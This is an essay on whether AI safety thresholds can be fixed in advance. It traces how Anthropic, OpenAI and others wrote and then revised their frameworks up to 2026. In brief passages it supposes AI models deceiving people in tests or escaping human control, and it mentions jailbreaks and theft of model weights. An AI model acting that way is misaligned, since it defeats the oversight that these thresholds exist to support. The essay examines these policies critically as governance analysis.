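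It would also require politicians to say publicly how many deaths they would tolerate, which few will want to do. As long as estimates of AI risk remain unreliable, whoever chooses how to measure it has much of the power. If Juniper's risk is 1 in 100,000 by one method and 1 in 1,000 by another, the standards committee decides whether Juniper passes the government's limit by choosing the method.

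## Can thresholds for AI risk be fixed in advance?

A standards committee choosing between two ways of measuring Juniper's risk has less power over the result if it must choose before anyone has tested Juniper. The same is true of a developer that writes its own threshold. But before testing, both also know less about what Juniper can do and how it might cause harm.

### If-then commitments

Precommitment means committing in advance to a set action if a stated condition is met. In AI policy it usually takes the form of an if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if those safeguards aren't ready.

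Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model can do this, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop determined people from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

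Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because it would involve people releasing weapons. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and argue that a model that does badly on them couldn't replace an expert adviser. They can also leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the tripwire.

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on a commitment like this, because those who expect the danger next year also expect the safeguards then, and those who think it will never come expect the commitment to require little more than some tests.

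The main reason to set the threshold early is that people judge results differently once they know what they want to do. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that an estimated risk is acceptable. Suppose Juniper's developer has announced a launch date, then learns that Juniper adds 0.6 percentage points to the yearly risk of a large cyberattack. Without a written threshold, the developer can easily find reasons why 0.6 is acceptable, but if it had published a threshold of 0.5, it would have to explain publicly why it changed its mind to launch anyway.

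### Why the best decision on the day can be a bad policy

Even a decision-maker with good aims and no launch date may do better with a rule. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the government's best choice is to protect them with expensive dams. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams, when it would have done better to ban the houses from the start.

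Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that is best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

The same thing can happen with Juniper in two steps. First, the developer decides whether to spend 2 units of money on safeguards. Then a regulator decides whether to allow the release. Without safeguards, Juniper would do 6 units of expected harm to other people. Blocking the release would cause a loss of 10 units, because the developer would lose 5 in income and patients would lose a medical tool worth 5 to them.

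| What happens | Cost to the developer | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds safeguards and releases Juniper | 2 | 2 |
| No safeguards, and the regulator allows the release | 0 | 6 |
| No safeguards, and the regulator blocks the release | 5 | 10 |

A regulator that decides case by case will allow the release without safeguards, because 6 is less than 10. The developer expects this, so it doesn't pay for safeguards, and society loses 6. If the regulator has to block any release without safeguards, the developer will pay 2 for them to avoid losing 5. Society then loses only 2, and the regulator never has to block anything.

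The rule works only if the developer thinks enforcement is likely enough. A commitment doesn't have to be unbreakable to work, though a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. If p is the probability that the regulator enforces the rule, the developer will build the safeguards when 5p > 2, which means p is above 40%. At 30%, it won't build them, and society's expected loss is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2, which is worse than having no rule.

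A company can similarly use a rule on its own staff. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits Anthropic's safety policy with getting many teams to work together on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. He doubts the company would have got as far without something like the policy. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, but his account is more persuasive because the essay mostly argues against rigid commitments.

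None of this helps anyone find a good rule. If the required safeguards turned out to be useless, society would lose the 2 units the developer spent on them plus the 6 units of harm that still happened, for a total of 8.

### What happened when medicine tried it

Medical researchers have a lot of experience with criteria fixed in advance. A drug trial can measure dozens of outcomes, and researchers who choose the main one afterwards have a good chance of finding something that improved. Registering the trial makes them name their main outcome in a public database before they know the results.

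*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of treatments for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the same US government institute.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | None | All |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

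In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. They might have reported these trials as successes if they had been free to choose their main outcome at the end.

Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. They found little change in the share of trials that used a placebo, but ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to stand out. The 8% may also be unusually low. Of the 120 very large trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 (about 28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

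Registering a plan also doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. In 58 of the 67 trials, the researchers had left out outcomes they had promised to report, added new ones without saying so, or otherwise departed from their plans. They had added 365 undeclared outcomes in all. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one they received, although all five were listed as endorsing the guidelines that the trials had broken.

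Those guidelines let researchers change their outcomes if they say so and give reasons. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes at the end of their own study and declared both. A published plan is therefore useful even when people depart from it, because outsiders can see the change and ask about it. Without published plans, outsiders couldn't have found any of the 365 additions.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because heart researchers know before a trial starts that deaths and heart attacks matter, while AI developers are much less sure what to count.

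### What nobody can write down beforehand

Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the most important risks from AI might be ones nobody had thought of, and that commitments written at the time could look ill-conceived later. He also thought if-then commitments suit a few large catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) considers it feasible to set capability thresholds for current and near-future models, but expects the thresholds to change, partly because the rest of society adapts. For example, if Juniper can exploit a flaw in hospital software, that ability is dangerous this year but may be nearly harmless next year, once hospitals have installed an update.

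A badly chosen commitment can also divert effort from better work. Anthropic's policy led it to concentrate on preventing theft of its models' weights. Karnofsky worries that the company may have neglected duller security work that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. It is reassuring when a model fails an easy biology test, but we learn little about the risk when it passes, because a model that can answer exam questions may or may not be able to guide a terrorist through months of laboratory work. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections against weapons-related misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone"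 and now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single "risk line" that a model would visibly cross.

A commitment can specify what to do when it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed, and Anthropic in effect treated that doubt as a reason to act. This approach is easier to accept when acting means running a filter than when it means halting work for years.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines commitments somebody might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since met or nearly met such conditions, and that companies should therefore pause. People may have got used to things that would once have alarmed them. The imagined commitment may also be poorly worded, since a model that deceives someone in an artificial test may be far from able to do serious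 damage. The commitment doesn't help to distinguish these explanations, because somebody writing in 2020 couldn't have known what the first deceptive models would be like.

Business contracts face the same problem. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every situation that could arise. Two companies signing a twenty-year deal can't list every war, strike and invention, so they often agree on who will decide what to do when something unexpected happens. Similarly, Juniper's developer might promise not to release a dangerous model to the public, and then find that the danger comes from the copies its own staff use.

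Even when everyone foresaw an event, it can be unclear whether a rule's wording covers it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the "open texture" of legal language. He thought no drafting could remove it completely, because the people who write a rule can't imagine every case, and so haven't decided what they would want in the ones they didn't imagine.

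Suppose Juniper's threshold is "breaks into a well-defended company network without human help". If Juniper does this alone in an afternoon, it has crossed the threshold. If a person solves one login puzzle for it along the way, people could reasonably disagree about whether it has. Hart didn't think such cases made rules useless, since most cases are clear. A developer can also reduce the number of unclear cases by writing more detailed definitions.

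### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as "don't drive faster than 50", and standards, such as "don't drive too fast". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that the two differ in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. "Only release the model if risk is low" and the European code's requirement for an "appropriate" safety margin are both standards in this sense.

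Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Rules therefore tend to be better when the same question comes up often. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 per use. Over n uses, the rule is cheaper if 100 + n < 10 + 4n, which is true when n is more than 30.

By this reasoning, Juniper's developer needs rules for its ransomware filter, which makes the same kind of decision millions of times a day. The developer may do better with a standard for deciding whether to release a new model, since it makes that decision only a few times a year and each release raises new questions. But if a wrong release could kill thousands of people, a careful rule might be worth writing even for a single use.

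The small number of large AI companies is another reason to prefer rules. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, study regulators who don't know what compliance would cost companies. A regulator that waits can learn from what companies do and then set a more suitable requirement. But companies that are large compared with the market will act strategically to influence that requirement. Juniper's developer might spend very little on safeguards this year so that the regulator concludes they are expensive and requires fewer of them. The developer gains nothing from this if the regulator has already fixed the rule.

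### No single step makes a model dangerous

Another difficulty, which better wording can't remove, is the sorites problem, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap doesn't seem to make it one. If that is always true, no number of grains is a heap.

Suppose Juniper's developer tests models on 1,000 simulated cyberattacks.

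1. A model that completes none of them isn't dangerous.
2. If a model that completes n attacks isn't dangerous, a model that completes n + 1 isn't dangerous either.
3. Therefore, a model that completes all 1,000 isn't dangerous.

The conclusion is absurd, so the second step must fail at some number, but nobody can say which. Some philosophers think there is an exact number that we can't know. Others think that for a range of numbers it is neither true nor false that the model is dangerous. On both views, more testing won't reveal the line, so somebody has to choose one.

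Better evidence about what a model can do would shrink Karnofsky's grey zone, but it would not solve this problem. People could know everything about Juniper's abilities and still have no reason to prefer a limit of 400 attacks to one of 401.

The threshold is only partly arbitrary, though. If everyone agrees that 200 completed attacks would be harmless and 600 would be dangerous, a limit of 950 is too high.

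An arbitrary limit can still be worth keeping. Many countries set the voting age at 18, even though people's judgment doesn't suddenly improve that day, because age is easy to check and nobody has to argue about each voter. Suppose Juniper's limit is 400 attacks and it completes 401. Its developer can truthfully say that the extra attack makes no difference. But if that justifies releasing Juniper, the same argument will justify releasing it at 402 and 403, and soon there will effectively be no limit. The space shuttle's engineers made a similar mistake when they compared each flight's damage with the damage they had already accepted.

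But a capability test is less precise than a birth certificate. If Juniper has a 40% chance of completing each attack, luck alone will typically move its score up or down by about 15, so two equally capable models could easily end up on opposite sides of the line. The consequences are also greater, because a developer whose model exceeds the limit by one attack might lose a year of sales, while someone a day too young to vote in an election loses only one vote.

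Smaller steps would help with both problems. Koessler and colleagues describe how an organisation can set several thresholds that trigger different responses. Juniper's developer could notify its board at 300 completed attacks, bring in outside testers at 350 and hold back the release at 400. Each threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer would have less to gain by arguing about any one of them.

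The reasons for keeping an arbitrary limit don't rule out ever changing it. If the developer has good evidence for raising its limit from 400 completed attacks to 450, and does so while its best model completes 100, it hasn't begun a pattern of loosening the limit whenever a model exceeds it. The same change is much harder to trust when Juniper has just scored 401.

### Should a harmless crossing count?

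In his review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz writes that he takes such thresholds seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses one in a way that looks harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act on a model that is obviously risky even if it hasn't technically crossed a threshold.

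He wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing "should not count", because people rushing to release a model will always find reasons not to count it. A simple calculation shows when he is right. Suppose ten models cross a threshold but only one is dangerous. Holding back a model causes a loss of 1, and releasing the dangerous one causes a loss of 50. A company that always honours the threshold holds back all ten, for a total loss of 10.

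Now suppose a company judges each case separately, correctly releases all nine harmless models, and recognises the dangerous one with probability p. Its expected cost is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 50, or 50 − 49p. This is less than 10 only if p is above 40/49, or about 82%. A company with a launch date may well recognise danger in its own product less often than that.

If the loss from holding back a model is 10 instead of 1, the threshold is a bad rule however poor the company's judgement is. Honouring it for all ten models would mean a loss of 100, twice the loss from releasing them all and accepting the harm. Karnofsky makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's old policy. He thinks its next thresholds could have forced the company to pause for years while its competitors carried on.

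When crossing a threshold has such burdensome consequences, a company is also under pressure to find that its models haven't crossed it. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the same incentive. A company that can't move the threshold can still choose a test that is less likely to reveal the abilities, or give the model less help during the test.

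Karnofsky also objects that condemning every retreat punishes companies for writing strict rules. He says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known how people would react to later changes. A company that never publishes a threshold can't be accused of breaking one, so critics who treat all loosening as dishonourable may lead other companies to make weaker promises.

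Mowshowitz accepts that companies could never risk making their rules strict if they could never loosen them, but he wants the bar for loosening them to be much higher, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. Karnofsky thinks that changing a policy at the last possible moment sends a worse signal than changing it earlier on principle.

The two of them therefore agree about timing more than they seem to, and critics could reserve their harshest criticism for changes that let a particular model through. But a company can often predict when its models will reach a threshold. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, so the company could change its policy early with those models in mind. The timing of a change makes it more or less suspicious, but people also have to look at the reasons for it.

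### Fixing the limit on harm first

Much of the case against fixed thresholds is that AI abilities and safeguards change quickly. How many deaths or how much damage people would tolerate probably changes more slowly. Koessler and colleagues make use of this difference by proposing to derive capability thresholds from a risk threshold, using a model of how an ability could lead to harm.

Suppose Juniper may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $100 million cyberattack. Its developer estimates that 100 criminal groups will try to use it each year and that each has a 5% chance of getting past the filter. If s is the chance that a group that gets past the filter succeeds in such an attack, the added risk is about 100 × 0.05 × s, or 5s. To keep 5s within 0.005, s can be at most 0.001, or 0.1%. The capability threshold is therefore the level of skill at which Juniper would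 give such a group a 1-in-1,000 chance of success.

If the police later report that 200 groups are trying, the developer has to halve that figure to 0.05%, while the limit on harm stays the same. Anyone can see which number changed and ask whether the new one is right, which is harder when a company simply announces a new capability threshold.

The estimates are the weak point, because a developer that puts the chance of getting past the filter at 1% instead of 5% can allow Juniper to be five times as likely to help a group succeed. Koessler and colleagues recognise that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies ask different assessors, including outsiders, about different steps of an attack, which makes it hard for any one assessor to manipulate the total.

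Under this proposal, risk thresholds would inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are so unreliable. A company could keep a capability threshold that is too loose according to its risk model if it has good reason to distrust the model. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the discretion that fixing the limit early was supposed to remove.

The scope of the limit also has to be fixed in advance. American regulators used to allow a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the previous total of 90. If Juniper's developer could switch between separate limits and a combined one after seeing the results, it could choose whichever let Juniper pass.

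Ziosi and colleagues report that recent proposals tie capability thresholds to numerical levels of risk and to specific accident scenarios, but that most developers still define acceptable risk in terms of model capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI's framework 20% for defining its risk tolerance. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition or give a maximum probability for such harm. Without a maximum probability, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has set those thresholds too high.

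## What has happened to thresholds that AI companies fixed in advance?

Anthropic published its first thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Both companies have since built models that reached some of their thresholds, or came too close for the companies to be sure they hadn't, and both have rewritten their rules.

### Anthropic's first promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which get stricter as models become more capable. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't provide the safeguards for the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

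Anthropic's models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic refused to include rivals' models in the baseline for the first criterion. It wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

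The policy allowed Anthropic to change its own rules. If a test turned out to be too cautious, the company would pause training, write a better test and update the public policy before continuing. It could also loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. So Anthropic's promise was partly to change its rules in public, with its board's approval, before acting on the new ones.

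Anthropic made the first big revision in October 2024. The original tests were supposed to be triggered while a model was still about a sixfold increase in training effort short of the danger, but Anthropic found that it couldn't measure that margin with any confidence and dropped the figure. It had also finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) lists both shortfalls in its history of the policy and says they posed minimal risk. The company then extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that the shorter one had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. That may be true, but missing a deadline by three days isn't enough reason to extend it by three months.

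In the same revision, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because its most accurate ones kept changing. It would instead have to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It also decided that the self-copying tasks were too easy to justify level 3 safeguards, and turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing.

### The threshold that led to action

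By 2025, the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds was a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below a threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to "act as though the model has surpassed" that threshold.

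On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had started work on the safeguards earlier because it expected that one of its next models might need them.

The safeguards were burdensome enough to count as a real consequence. Anthropic filtered users' requests and the model's answers, which used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. It also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would have to copy them slowly or risk setting off an alarm.

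This is the best evidence that a threshold fixed in advance can work. Anthropic had decided in advance what to do if it was in doubt, and it followed through. In a post about its 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy spurred it to develop better filters.

Anthropic also made its level 3 security standard easier to meet on 14 May, eight days before the release. The old standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded every sophisticated insider, meaning any employee who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is sensible, but it would have been just as sensible a year earlier, and Anthropic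 doesn't explain why it made the change that week.

A company can respond to a threshold in good faith and still fail to deliver the safeguard. The filters didn't run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, and nobody at the company noticed the gap for almost a year.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic called the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, turns the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

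It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that could greatly accelerate AI research. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, in which case Anthropic will at least match them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic considers likely. In other words, the company promises to wait when waiting wouldn't cost it its place in the race. (It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.)

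Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while careless companies carried on, they would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also points out that a single company may be unable to meet the highest security standard, which the research organisation RAND has called "currently not possible". Anthropic also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, partly because laboratory studies take so long that stronger models have appeared before the results were ready.

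Anthropic says it could have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to meet. It decided this would go against the spirit of the policy, and it deserves some credit for that, since few outsiders could have proved that the definitions were too loose.

Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London, disliked the rewrite at first but later warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic also didn't lower any of its existing safeguards. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk, because doing so under the old policy would have drawn much more criticism. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise thinks Anthropic is "basically giving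 up on hard commitments" and respects it for doing so openly.

The rewrite also changed what counts as a catastrophe, though Anthropic's post doesn't mention this. The 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The 2026 policy refers to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that caused $300 billion in damage would have counted in 2023, but it might not now.

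### Did Anthropic narrow its threshold for novel weapons?

Anthropic has a second, higher threshold for weapons that go beyond known ones. It revised this threshold on 26 May 2026, three months after the rewrite. The new wording also appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July.

| | February 2026 | After the May 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" someone make and use such weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle |
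| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| How to tell | Not stated | The team could manage without one of the world's few hundred or so leading specialists |
| How much damage | "Far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "Comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |

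In his review of Anthropic's August risk report, Mowshowitz complains that the new version "narrows" the threshold to replacing scarce experts. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring the others. For example, suppose a team includes a leading specialist, and a model helps the team finish a weapon in one year instead of five. That would probably count as significant help under the old wording, but the model might not cross the new threshold because it hasn't replaced anybody.

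The threshold also became wider in one respect, which Mowshowitz doesn't mention. It now covers a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, which the February standard didn't. The new wording is also easier to apply, because biologists can discuss whether a team would still need a particular kind of expert, whereas "significantly" could mean almost anything.

Anthropic says only that it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". To judge the change, readers most need to know whether any of Anthropic's models would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. They can't tell, because the changelog doesn't include a test result.

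By then, Anthropic also had less reason to avoid crossing the threshold. Under its 2025 policy, it expected a similar threshold to require level 4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined. Since February 2026, its own plan has been to extend protections at least as strong as level 3 to more uses of the model and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

### What OpenAI changed

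OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and the company said it wouldn't release a model above "medium". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI dropped the two lower grades in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability must now have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is released, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development.

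The two rules are more similar than Fortune (2025) suggested when it presented the change as a retreat because OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models. The 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could have released a dangerous model with excellent safeguards under either version. But the old rule set a maximum grade for the remaining risk, while under the new one OpenAI decides case by case what "sufficiently" means.

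OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It had decided to track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible, but it doesn't say which of these conditions persuasion fails. It now handles mass manipulation through its usage rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning, and through investigations of misuse.

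On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", the framework's highest grade, in Astra, a model it was about to release. It had reached this conclusion the night before. Like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI took its own doubt seriously and told the public quickly.

Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new rules could well be stricter, since OpenAI was also adding stronger monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development. But it was changing its thresholds just when they had started to matter, which fixing them in advance was supposed to prevent.

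### Thresholds that move with the market

Some companies have written rules that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks compare their models' risk with that of rivals' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The brief counts xAI among the thirteen but doesn't report such a rule in its framework.

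| Company | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: rivals' models don't count, except in an extreme emergency | October 2024: may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | 2023: no such rule | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: no such rule | February 2025: following its own protocols "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones. September 2025: drops that line, but may still relax security if similar public models have less |
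| Meta | February 2025: a model is critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" | None in the brief |

OpenAI attaches four conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

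Meta has built the comparison into the threshold itself. Read literally, its rule means that if Meta and a competitor each have a model that could help terrorists carry out the same attack, neither model is critical, because the terrorists could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

The argument for such rules is that if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, a company that keeps strict safeguards pays for them without making anyone safer. It may also lose customers to a careless rival, although the frameworks don't list that as a reason.

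The argument depends on whether criminals switch to the model with the weaker filter. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a cyberattack, and Juniper's filter stops 99% of them while a rival's stops 90%. If all 1,000 know this and use the rival, 100 of them get help however good Juniper's filter is. But suppose 800 use Juniper out of habit and the other 200 use the rival. Then 8 people get help from Juniper and 20 from the rival, for a total of 28. If Juniper's developer weakens its filter to 91%, which is still better than the rival's, 72 people get help from Juniper and the total rises to 92.

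Williams and colleagues think criminals may well not know which model is most dangerous, or may find it hard to switch. Some criminals could also combine two models with different strengths. The argument is even weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms its own users, whatever other chatbots do. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

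A company would also have to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work. Anthropic couldn't tell in May 2025 whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and it would know much less about a rival's model.

Even if every company judged its rivals correctly, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. OpenAI's fourth condition makes a collapse in standards less likely, but a company can satisfy it by being slightly better than the worst. These rules therefore seem defensible for misuse that criminals could easily carry out with a rival's model, but hard to defend for accidents or loss of control.

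### Which changes came before the results?

| Date | Change | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops naming its tests in advance | Replaced, because the best tests kept changing | Before any of its models needed level 3 safeguards |
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops the sixfold margin and tests less often | Loosened | After falling short on both |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a higher weapons threshold, but drops its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below | Tightened and loosened | Seven weeks before its first level 3 release |
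| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion and adds its rule about rivals | Loosened | No result named |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Loosened | Eight days before the standard took effect |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind removes the line making its protocols depend on others | Slightly tightened | No result named |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause and replaces lists of future safeguards with a call for strong arguments | Loosened, partly because tests had become ambiguous | Two weeks after saying that one research threshold was getting hard to rule out |
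| April 2026 | Anthropic rewords its threshold for AI-accelerated research | Clarified, by its own account | Covered by the same doubts |
| May 2026 | Anthropic changes its threshold for novel weapons | Narrower route, lower level of damage | No result named |
| August 2026 | OpenAI starts rewriting its framework | More safeguards, thresholds under revision | Eleven days after it couldn't rule out Critical capability |

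More of the changes in this list loosened a threshold than tightened one, and several came within weeks of a result or a release. This pattern doesn't prove bad faith, because companies learn most about a threshold when a model gets near it, so honest corrections would also cluster around those times. But honest corrections should include both loosening and tightening, unless the first versions were generally too strict. Anthropic thinks its own first versions were too strict, at least for a company acting alone.

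### Did the promises bind?

Anthropic kept its promise when the safeguards were manageable, and withdrew it before reaching levels that might have required a long pause. The company may have made unwise promises early on and corrected them once it understood the competition better, or companies may keep such promises only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Both explanations fit most of the record. Anthropic was open about giving up its promise to pause, even though this somewhat hurt its reputation, which favours the first explanation, but the change it made eight days before a release favours the second.

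Anthropic didn't have to pause for Claude Opus 4, but its promise to pause may still have been useful. Staff knew that a late filter could delay the model, and they had the filter ready. If that pressure helped, removing it from the higher levels should make safeguards there arrive later.

Anthropic now relies on a public list of safety goals to create similar pressure. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them, by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than completing one, and the company has since replaced the goal of launching projects with more detailed ones. It grades its own progress and can change the goals, though it says it will try not to make them easier just because it is failing to meet them.

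Some thresholds may never take effect because nobody can tell when a model has crossed them. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement depends on a "generational" improvement but doesn't define one.

The rule that held up best was Anthropic's promise to treat a model as dangerous if the company couldn't show otherwise. This rule led Anthropic to introduce safeguards in May 2025, when nobody could say whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic instead promises to discuss in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed each threshold. If the company is unsure, it can truthfully say it doesn't believe it has.

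## Had Anthropic crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research by mid-2026?

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not by enough to cross the company's threshold. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold. The threshold's wording hadn't changed in between, and the two best-known estimates of the speed-up, 1.97 times for July and 1.9 times for October, are almost the same.

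### A limit on pace

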